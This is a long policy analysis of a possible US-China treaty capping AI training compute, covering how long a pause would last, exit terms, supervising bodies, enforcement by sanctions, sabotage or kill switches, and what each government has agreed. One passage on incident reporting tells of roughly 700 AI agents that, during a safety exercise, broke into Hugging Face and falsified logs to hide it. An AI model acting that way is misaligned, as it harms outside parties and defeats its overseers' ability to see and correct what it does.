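A treaty that is worth keeping at first may not stay that way. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The pause can last as long as each country gains at least as much from pausing as it loses from the monitoring needed to deter a secret restart. The pause might fail even while it benefits both countries, because both racing is also a possible outcome.

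In Gan's model, the pause gets harder to sustain over time because both countries keep adding chips. If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's example, a follower that secretly restarts would need 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months after two years. As that time shrinks, the leader has less time to notice and respond, so it must pay for closer monitoring. After 18.9 months, when the follower could catch up in about 6.9 months, monitoring begins to cost more than the pause is worth.

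Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the pause to 31.8 months, while doubling it would make a pause unworkable from the start. Verified safety research by both sides would extend the pause to 25.5 months. A follower with as much compute as the leader would require about 2.7 times as much monitoring, because it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. A pause might therefore be easier to keep now, while China has far less compute than the United States.

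Gan chose the values that the two countries place on each outcome and based much of the example on one scenario, so the dates are illustrations, not forecasts. The explanation of why the pauses end is easier to trust, and it suggests that they would last longer if a treaty also limited the production of new chips. Without such a limit, even the longest pause in these examples would fall well short of the five years that Finke recommends for a first agreement.

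### How easy should it be to leave?

Finke surveyed the exit terms of eight treaties or groups of treaties. The terms deal mainly with states that want to leave early. None sets specific conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose.

| Treaty | Notice a leaver must give | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years, with no reason needed | Japan left |
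| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | North Korea left, though others dispute it |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | Nobody has left |
| START, on long-range nuclear weapons | 6 months | A later treaty replaced it |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | Nobody has left |
| Paris Agreement | 1 year, after the first 3 years | The United States has left twice |
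| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol | 1 year, after the first 4 years | Nobody has left |

Finke gives six months as the notice period for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Article X requires three. Arms treaties made after 1945 generally require a departing state to explain what extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, though the state judges this for itself. The 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons adds that a state at war cannot leave until the war is over, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

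Small gaps in an exit clause can matter. North Korea suspended its first withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 with one day of the notice period left. When it resumed the withdrawal in 2003, it claimed that only that one day remained. An AI treaty could prevent this by requiring a state that resumes a suspended withdrawal to restart the notice period.

Finke expects governments to want the option of leaving because their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. A state that feels trapped might break the rules instead. To set the notice period, he imagines that an outsider, previously far behind, has obtained enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. Members should be free to resume development before that data centre is ready. The fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build, so he recommends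 four months' notice. That is fairly short, since only 28 per cent of the 86 international agreements in one study had notice periods of four months or less.

If members could reliably monitor chips in outside countries, they would see the danger earlier and could accept a longer period. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would not include a right to leave. He points to the relative success of the naval treaty, which locked its members in for about 14 years. Even without a right to leave, a state might use the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties to claim that circumstances had fundamentally changed. Finke thinks a likely ground for such a claim would be that an outsider was close to overtaking the members.

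A short notice period also helps a member that wants to leave and race. In the earlier example, a country needed four months to restart its AI programme after discovering that its rival had cheated. If the rival instead withdrew openly with four months' notice, the country would have just enough time to restart. If restarting took six months, the rival would have a two-month head start.

Under Finke's plan, the treaty would run for five years while a new organisation worked out when it would be safe to relax the limits. If the parties could not agree on the organisation's proposals, they could extend the treaty for two more years or let it end. He admits that companies expecting the treaty to end could spend its last months preparing for a burst of development.

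The MIRI draft makes leaving much harder. A state that withdraws has 12 months in which it must help neutralise its large chip clusters and anything else that could help it build superintelligence. MIRI wants this because members would hold most of the world's AI chips, so a departing state would be more dangerous than a typical outsider. If it later raced for superintelligence, it would face the same measures as any other violator, possibly including sabotage.

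Leaving a treaty would be very expensive if a state had to replace its AI chips. Stanford HAI's and Epoch AI's figures together suggest that the United States has about 12 million H100-equivalents, which would cost some $370 billion to replace at about $30,000 each. The prospect of that cost would make a government as hesitant to join the treaty as to leave it.

The better exit terms depend on who is likely to leave. If a cautious member might need to respond to an outside threat, Finke's short notice protects it, while the MIRI draft would disarm it just as the threat appeared. If the state likely to leave is one that wants to race, the MIRI draft's longer wind-down is safer for everyone else. A treaty could combine the two, allowing a quick exit if inspectors confirmed that another country had passed the cap and requiring a slow one otherwise.

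The duty to wind down would be easiest to apply to countries that kept their chips in other members' data centres. The United States and China would probably keep theirs at home, and a government that had decided to race would have little reason to help dismantle them.

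## Who would supervise the treaty, and how could it be enforced?

A government that has decided to race will stop only if someone notices, establishes that it has broken the treaty and is prepared to act. Treaty designers have proposed giving these tasks to an inspecting agency like the IAEA, to a small council led by the United States and China, or to a joint laboratory that does all frontier AI work itself. These bodies differ in which states control them, what they may inspect, who decides whether a state has broken a rule and who responds if it has.

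### An agency like the IAEA

IAEA inspectors measure the nuclear material at sites that states have declared and compare the results with each state's records. If they find a problem, the agency's board of 35 governments votes on whether the state has broken its obligations, and it can report the state to the United Nations Security Council. The agency cannot impose sanctions or use force. The Security Council can order both, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto the order.

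An AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would inspect data centres instead of nuclear facilities. The leaders who called for a UN body on AI in September 2026 had the IAEA in mind, according to *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and independently audit limits on frontier AI development.

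An independent agency's main strength is that other governments can believe it. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. UN inspectors in Iraq had found no proof of this, and after the invasion American investigators concluded that Iraq had no such stockpiles. If Washington or Beijing accused the other of a secret training run, third countries would want an assessment from a body with less to gain.

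But an agency's findings may lead to action slowly or not at all. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach only in September 2005, three years after its secret enrichment site was exposed, and the Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006. In 2011 the board reported Syria to the Security Council for secretly building a reactor, which Israel had bombed almost four years earlier. Russia and China voted against the referral, and the Council took no action.

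### The MIRI draft's council

The MIRI draft gives control to an executive council that would begin with two members, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues say this reflects who matters most in AI. They would let the council admit other powerful states or states with particular leverage over AI development. A technical body would keep the register of chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the rules. The council would appoint its director-general for four years but could dismiss them at any time.

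A developer would have to show the technical body the code and data for any training run large enough to need approval, then get written consent from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. A party could also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. If the council agreed, the country concerned would have to open the site within 24 hours, though no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

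The council could act only if all its members agreed. China and the United States could therefore each veto an inspection of its own suspected sites, or a finding that it had breached the treaty.

To compensate, the draft has the United States and China each run a separate verification effort that builds on their own intelligence agencies. The technical body must give both countries everything it learns. A party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence can also take "protective actions", up to destroying hardware, without asking the council first. The council reviews the action afterwards, again by consensus, so either the United States or China could block a ruling against its own action.

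For other states, the procedure is fast by diplomatic standards. An accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council then ordered an inspection at once, the state would have one more day to open the site. A data centre with 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in those six days, 20 times the draft's limit for a training run.

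Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign a treaty, because few states recognise it as a country. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangement. Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States, although it is not a party to the NPT.

### A joint laboratory

The 2023 MAGIC plan would give a single laboratory a monopoly on advanced AI and share the benefits among member states. A state that can already use the best model gains less by secretly building another, so a joint laboratory would reduce the temptation to cheat.

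Inspectors would still have to make sure that nobody else was training frontier models. The plan relies on a moratorium among its members and does not work out how to enforce it. The laboratory's staff would also be a risk, because an engineer who went home after five years there could help build a rival.

In 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or control all dangerous nuclear work, and that no state should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union refused the plan, which would have required it to admit inspectors and forgo a bomb while the Americans still had theirs. Founders of an AI laboratory would face a similar dispute over how much American companies should give up, and when.

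Scher and colleagues reject a joint project for now. They argue that it would end the race without solving the problem of control, which an international staff would understand no better than today's companies do. However, they suggest that a globally monitored project might be one of the conditions for eventually lifting the ban.

| | Agency like the IAEA | MIRI council | Joint laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
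| Who controls it | A board of several dozen states | The United States and China at first | Its member states |
| What it may inspect | Mainly declared sites | Chip clusters, medium-sized training runs and suspicious sites | Its own work, unless members add inspectors |
| Who decides that a state broke a rule | The board, by vote | The council, by consensus | The plan leaves this open |
| Who acts | The Security Council and individual states | The council or any party | Member states |

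### Vetoes, capture and delay

A treaty can deny the accused state a veto over inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on the convention but did not adopt this rule, so under their draft the United States or China can lawfully veto an inspection. With the rule, either could still refuse to admit inspectors, but only by openly breaking the treaty. However, a great power that expected to lose such votes might refuse to sign, as the Soviet Union did in 1946.

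Some also fear that authoritarian members would capture the supervising body. Several governments have used the wanted notices of Interpol, the international police organisation, to pursue political opponents abroad. In 2018 China arrested Interpol's president, Meng Hongwei, who was also a Chinese vice-minister. A government could similarly fill an AI agency with its intelligence officers or delay inspections of its allies.

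Counting chips leaves less room for politics than deciding who is a criminal. The MIRI draft also requires both an American and a Chinese signature for each larger training run, so Chinese inspectors could not approve a Chinese project alone, though they could delay an American one without good reason.

Consensus also causes delay. Even an emergency cut in the draft's limits lapses after 30 days unless the council agrees to keep it. Scher and colleagues favour consensus partly because it makes the limits hard to loosen. But a deadlocked council would leave the limits fixed while algorithms improved, which would loosen them in practice. Negotiators could avoid this by having the limits fall automatically each year unless the council agreed to suspend the reduction.

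Smaller countries might object that the council gives two powers control over everyone. The United States and China could amend the whole treaty between themselves, while other parties could only make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years. American and Chinese inspectors would also see the training code of French or Indian companies. The Tribune warns that a dialogue between Washington and Beijing could eventually become an effort to set rules for everyone else.

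The same article notes that the two powers' competition for markets may limit any collusion and give countries such as India some leverage. The Netherlands and South Korea have more leverage because chipmakers need Dutch machines and South Korean memory. They could demand seats on the council in return for cooperating, but each new member would bring another veto.

### Concentrating control over computing

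Thierer thinks a global AI regulator would be unwise and unlikely to work. He warns that sweeping controls could limit liberties, create hostility between nations and block technologies that would reduce other dangers. A treaty body would know where every large group of chips was and which projects were asking to use them. Its officials could favour some companies, shut out others or help a government watch its critics.

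Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse their draft's controls, which centralise chips, monitor training runs and track researchers. But they argue that the present course is more dangerous, because if a private company built a superintelligence and managed to control it, perhaps one to ten people would command the world's most powerful technology. Scher and colleagues would define the regulators' authority narrowly and require openness about how it was used. The technical body could also exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other safe work from the limits.

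This reply will mainly persuade people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Someone who doubts it is coming would see a real loss of freedom in exchange for protection from a speculative danger. The reply also doesn't justify a joint laboratory, which would give one institution the most advanced AI, whereas a halt would keep it from everyone.

### Penalties, from publicity to force

The mildest penalty is to expose the violation publicly. Exposure ended most of the illegal CFC-11 production in China, where the violators were companies and the government was willing to close them down. When the government itself is violating the treaty, exposure mainly warns other countries, and the accuser may have to reveal a spy or an intercepted message to convince them.

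The council in MIRI's draft treaty could order extra monitoring, demand that a violator give up chips, and call for sanctions. Except in emergencies, parties would be expected to try measures such as trade restrictions and visa bans before using force.

Sanctions have hurt North Korea and Iran without reliably changing their policies. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, but the war continued. Sanctions can take years to work, while a large declared data centre could finish a forbidden training run within a month. Denying a violator new chips would mainly hinder its next project.

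A cyberattack could take effect within days. Attackers might corrupt the training data, damage the cooling equipment or cut the power. But developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so an interruption may set them back only hours unless the attackers also spoil the copies or destroy hardware. Stuxnet wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. If the attack stays secret, other states also won't learn that cheating was punished.

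Seizing or destroying the chips would set a project back furthest. The MIRI draft gathers large chip clusters in declared sites partly because this makes them easier to disable. The draft would require a party that attacked to publish its reasons, identify its targets and say what would make it stop, and would bar it from annexing territory. The attack would need to come before training ended, because the owners could then copy the finished model elsewhere.

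Attacks can backfire too. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a much larger secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991.

Scher and colleagues justify protective actions by the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and in 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Parties to the draft treaty would promise in advance not to retaliate against an attack that met the treaty's conditions, but a non-party would have made no such promise.

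The draft also treats any unauthorised AI development beyond its training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, smaller than the one that produced DeepSeek's V3, could therefore be grounds for protective action, although the draft requires any response to be necessary and proportionate.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States can threaten to sabotage AI projects even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that such threats may soon deter the major powers from trying to build superintelligence. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the cold war's mutual assured destruction. A state would have little reason to try to dominate the others, because it would expect them to derail its project by covert sabotage or open cyberattacks and, as a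 last resort, by bombing its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are analysing a situation that is already forming, not advocating attacks.

MAIM addresses the complaint that a treaty binds only the states that obey it, because deterrence does not require consent. A country that refuses to sign may decide not to fund a data centre for a very large training run if it expects others to wreck the project before it is finished. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that under mutual deterrence both sides slow down, whereas in a race each tries to slow the other while speeding up itself.

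The threat works only if rivals can tell which projects are dangerous, and satellite pictures do not show that. Suppose one large project in 50 is an attempt to build superintelligence, and intelligence agencies flag 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Of 1,000 projects, they would flag 18 dangerous ones and 49 harmless ones. If rivals attacked every flagged project, nearly three attacks in four would hit a harmless one.

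Rivals also need a shared idea of what would justify an attack. A nuclear test is a clear event, but AI improves in steps, and no single step may seem worth a war. A state could keep advancing until it was too late to stop, or its rival could attack over a step the state had thought was permitted. A treaty would make deterrence more stable by setting a numerical limit and having inspectors check compliance.

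The danger of escalation may also grow as AI improves. *Against racing to AGI* points out that covert sabotage could become harder as surveillance technology gets better. If frontier projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks, states would be left with only the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. A rival that expected this might attack early, while sabotage still worked. *Superintelligence Strategy* says MAIM can prevent escalation if states maintain it carefully, but they would have to maintain it as the technology changed.

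Even a limited cyberattack could look like the start of a war. In September 2026, an American and a Chinese expert proposed ways to reduce a related danger (Brookings, *Advancing human control of military AI*, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would forbid AI to decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He also proposes a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents.

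These ideas concern military accidents and are not a system for supervising AI development, but they could make enforcement safer. Under Sisson's proposal, a government could still sabotage a data centre, but a person would have to give the order. With a hotline, that government could explain that its attack had a limited purpose.

A hotline doesn't help if one side won't answer, as happened in February 2023, when Chinese officials refused to take American calls about a suspected spy balloon. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says Chinese officials will not want to talk until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days or longer. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

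### Could anyone punish a nuclear power?

Nuclear weapons do not protect a country from every penalty. Russia has faced years of sanctions. In May 2025 India and Pakistan struck each other's territory, and in June Ukrainian drones destroyed some of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers. These attacks did not lead to nuclear war, but they also did not force a nuclear power to give up anything it considered vital. A government that expected superintelligence to decide its future might take much greater risks to protect its AI project.

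The simplest penalty for breaking the treaty is for the other side to resume development too. In the earlier illustrative game, if a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, a state holding back alone expects a payoff of 14 and would get 44 by joining the race, so its threat to resume is believable. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000, racing would lower its payoff from −31 to −46, so a rival might not believe the threat. The governments that fear AI most would then have a greater need for some other penalty.

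The state that expects −31 might consider sabotaging its rival's project. Suppose an attack has a 60 per cent chance of restoring mutual restraint, worth 70, but may also start a war as bad as an AI catastrophe. If neither happens, the state still expects −31. With a 5 per cent chance of war, attacking is worth about −19, which is better than doing nothing. With a 10 per cent chance, it is worth about −67. The break-even point is a little over 6 per cent, and no intelligence agency could estimate the risk of war that precisely.

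A less dangerous approach would let each country stop the other's chips without attacking them. Scher and colleagues mention kill switches inside data centres that would let American and Chinese officials permanently shut off each other's chip clusters. Another option is to make new chips that need regular approval from several parties to keep running. If approvals lasted 30 days, a violator with 100,000 H100s might still finish a run of 10^26 FLOP before they expired. If they lasted a week, the violator could complete only about a quarter of that run.

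Countries could also keep important AI infrastructure in a third country, which could confiscate it if its owner left the treaty. All these arrangements would give foreigners power over computers that a country's banks and hospitals might rely on, and a hacker might learn to trigger the switches. None of the arrangements would work on hidden chips. Scher and colleagues leave such measures out of the draft, although the measures could stop a nuclear power's declared data centres without a military attack. Both governments would have to install them while they still wanted the treaty to work.

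## Would the United States and China sign such a treaty and keep to it?

By late November 2026 neither government had publicly offered to limit the size of its companies' training runs, let alone to give the other the power to switch off its chips. They had agreed to talk, to warn each other about serious AI incidents and, according to the American treasury secretary, to keep people involved in military decisions. To go further, each would have to want a limit and make its own officials, companies and successors respect it.

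### What has Washington refused?

Through most of 2026, the Trump administration objected to any international regulator for AI. In February, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a summit in New Delhi that countries should reject global governance and pursue "real AI sovereignty", partly by adopting American technology (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). In June, Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, said governments should not see AI mainly as something to restrict (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

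In September President Trump began calling all AI "superintelligence", or "SI", so American officials now usually use the word to mean AI in general. Trump dismissed warnings that AI could "kill us all" in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September. The next day Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control". He accepted international dialogue as long as it did not lead to global governance, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reported that he also denied that rapid progress was a reason to pause.

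Trump sounded different two months later, after meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November. He told Fox News that both of them wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if these would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, gives fuller quotations). On 20 November he told reporters that superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move for Trump, and noted that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. Yet VOA's report on the Shenzhen meeting also quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

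Trump may object to a world regulator but not to a deal with Xi. If so, a council run by the United States and China, as in the MIRI draft, would suit him better than a UN agency. But a compute cap would hold back the leading country first, and he has promised to keep the American lead. He also said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, which would rule out keeping each side's chips in a third country.

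### Congress and the American public

Some Democrats in Congress want more than guardrails. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said this could not wait until 2027. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had already proposed stopping new AI computing capacity in the United States. Senator Mark Kelly's two June bills are narrower. According to Frudd, they would preserve human judgement and accountability in how the military uses AI, and neither has passed.

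A formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. In 1999 only 48 senators supported the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. No comparable count exists for an AI treaty, but the few members who support a pause number far fewer than 67.

The public seems more willing than Congress to slow down. Gallup found in 2025 that 80 per cent of American adults wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed AI development. In a survey that year for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue, 64 per cent said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or that nobody should ever build it. But 79 per cent of Gallup's respondents also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many of them must therefore want both the rules and an American lead, and the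 polls do not show which they would give up if China refused to slow down.

KJZZ reports that voters from both parties opposed unchecked data centre building in the November 2026 midterm elections, and that critics object to the sites' noise and pollution. A politician could respond by moving a data centre to another district, which would not limit AI training.

### What has Beijing offered?

China's officials speak more warmly of international rules, but they have dismissed calls to slow AI development as an American attempt to keep control of the technology. In the Security Council's September debate, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" by monopolising technology. He asked countries to share open-source AI and said large technology companies should submit to legal regulation and public oversight.

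At the White House the next day, Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). Trump had written earlier that day that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. Neither leader proposed a limit on training. According to the same article, Xi wanted the United States to loosen controls on advanced chips and end arms sales to Taiwan, among other things. China would probably raise both demands if an American negotiator asked for a compute cap.

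China has made its own proposals for governing AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for human control, risk testing and a larger role for developing countries, and opposed exclusive groups of states. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. At a conference in Shanghai a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, according to Asia Times (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes Beijing as not opposed to international oversight within the UN.

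These proposals would give China a strong influence in any international body and its partners access to AI, but they would not stop anyone from training a larger model. Fu's support for open-source AI would also be hard to reconcile with a treaty that banned the release of powerful open-weight models, which are among China's most successful AI exports. China's willingness to discuss oversight is therefore better evidence that it would join an international body than that it would accept a cap on training.

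### Does China have no comparable restrictions?

China already regulates generative AI. Opponents of American regulation often say that it would burden American companies while their Chinese competitors went free, but this is wrong as a general statement. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must meet rules on content and training data, and services able to influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. A technical standard that regulators have used since 2024 calls for developers to test a model with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of its answers must be acceptable.

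American federal law requires no such test before a company releases a chatbot. A California law passed in 2025 requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, but they do not need permission to release a model.

The Chinese rules are stricter about release, but most of the 31 risks they cover concern forbidden political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial rights. The 2023 measures also exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public, so a military laboratory or a company experimenting in private can train a model of any size. Neither China nor the United States caps training compute, which is the kind of limit a treaty would impose.

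To enforce a cap, Chinese regulators would have to check models earlier, before training, and also check work that is never made public.

### What have the two governments agreed?

The two countries first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. At their Beijing summit two years later, Trump and Xi agreed to resume them. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, as saying that the two leading AI powers needed to promote development and improve governance together. Such vague wording was typical of the summit. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the summit and finds that the US publicized deals, while China publicized a doctrine.

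The talks began in September, alongside trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the AI talks "candid, in-depth and constructive". In 2024, diplomats and science officials led the American and Chinese teams. Trade negotiators now do most of the coordinating because they meet often and have a fairly stable channel, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. According to the analysis, this will probably shift the talks towards export controls. It also makes it easier for either government to exchange concessions on AI safety for concessions on soybeans or chips.

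After Xi's visit to Washington, both governments published texts, neither of which limits what a company may build. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council confirmed almost the same terms the next day, but used "AI" throughout instead of "Super Intelligence".

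The channel still needs rules. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would require a warning or what a warning would contain. In interviews with VOA, technology policy consultant Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

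Triolo added that both governments would first have to make their own companies report incidents to them. An incident in July 2026 showed the difficulty. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company took about a week to find that its agents were the likely attackers. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, the American government could not have warned Beijing during that week, because it would not have known that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

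On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). That would help prepare for a treaty, because if American and Chinese testers agreed on how to measure a dangerous ability, negotiators would have one less point to settle.

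### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. The quoted sentence does not mention the military.

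The lack of a text matters because Bessent described the agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in any military decision, then said in the same interview that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The first version would forbid a drone to choose its own target, while the second would let a general order an attack and leave machines to choose the targets. The second would be easier to reconcile with the Autonomous Warfare Command that the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced in September.

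Biden and Xi had made a narrower but firmer promise in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included it in their official accounts. Neither that promise nor the Shenzhen agreement limits how capable AI becomes. Bessent said the Shenzhen agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories had to stay at the frontier.

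No later exchange on AI had been publicly reported by late November. Reports of the summit do not mention a separate session of the new dialogue, although China had promised one for that month in its September text. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Political disputes can also close such channels. The American and Chinese armed forces have held talks on safety at sea under a 1998 agreement. China suspended them in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The talks were working well in November 2026, when the two navies met in Shanghai during the week of the summit. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) adds that the two militaries had also discussed crisis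 communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. But if an AI channel closed for 20 months, inspectors who depended on it would be unable to monitor far more than one training run.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the United States and China can agree on. He thinks cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. The two governments' agreements so far have not required either to slow its AI progress, so they are weak evidence of how the governments would respond to a proposal that did require it.

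### The Finnish and Norwegian call

Other governments have asked for more. In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Press reports differ on the number of supporters. The official text, on the Finnish president's website, had 22 names on 21 September and was still open for other leaders to endorse. The names were Finland's president and prime minister, and one leader each from the European Commission, Norway, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

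The signatories want companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and they ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses a capability threshold. They do not propose a compute cap or a pause, and signing creates no legal obligation.

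Nobody signed for the United States or China. Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea were also missing from the September list. The Netherlands and Germany have some leverage over new chips, because the Dutch company ASML makes chipmaking machines and the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors for the most advanced ones. Neither country could stop the United States or China from training models on chips they already own.

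### Could Beijing make its own officials comply?

A Chinese leader who sincerely accepted a cap would still need provincial and city governments to apply it. Local officials win promotion partly by bringing in growth and investment, and an AI company or a large data centre brings both. Anhui province has strongly backed the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and Guizhou has built much of its recent economy around cloud computing. A local leader might warn such a company before an inspection, or leave some of its chips off a list.

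Something similar happened with air pollution between 2013 and 2017, when the central government ordered large cuts in smog. Officials in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by underreporting pollution, disabling monitoring equipment and delaying enforcement. The situation improved after Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local governments. The illegal use of CFC-11 by Chinese foam factories also fell only after the central government stepped in.

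Beijing eventually got its way in both cases, but it took years, which might be too slow for an AI treaty. A province that hid a thousand H100s could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in about a month. Local officials would find it much harder to hide the tens of thousands of chips needed for a frontier run, partly because Beijing would also be looking for them. Under international law, China would be responsible for what its local governments did, even if its leaders knew nothing about it. A treaty would therefore need a way to determine whether a province had disobeyed Beijing or the state itself had cheated before anyone imposed penalties.

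Foreign inspectors could help the central government here. International nuclear inspectors already visit civilian sites in China and can check measurements there, although the national agencies they work with are under Communist Party leadership. An AI treaty could similarly rely on joint teams to count chips, without requiring China to change its system of government.

China has also kept promises only in part. In September 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. FireEye, an American security company, recorded a steep fall in Chinese intrusions, though the fall had begun about a year earlier. In 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency said that China was clearly breaking the agreement, but that attacks were still far fewer than before 2015. Partial compliance like this would slow an AI race but would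 not reassure anyone who thought a single secret project could be fatal.

### Could Washington bind its next president?

Chinese negotiators have their own reasons to doubt that the United States would keep to a treaty, including its two exits from the Paris Agreement. In 2018 Trump withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran had dismantled equipment under the deal and could not get back what it had given up.

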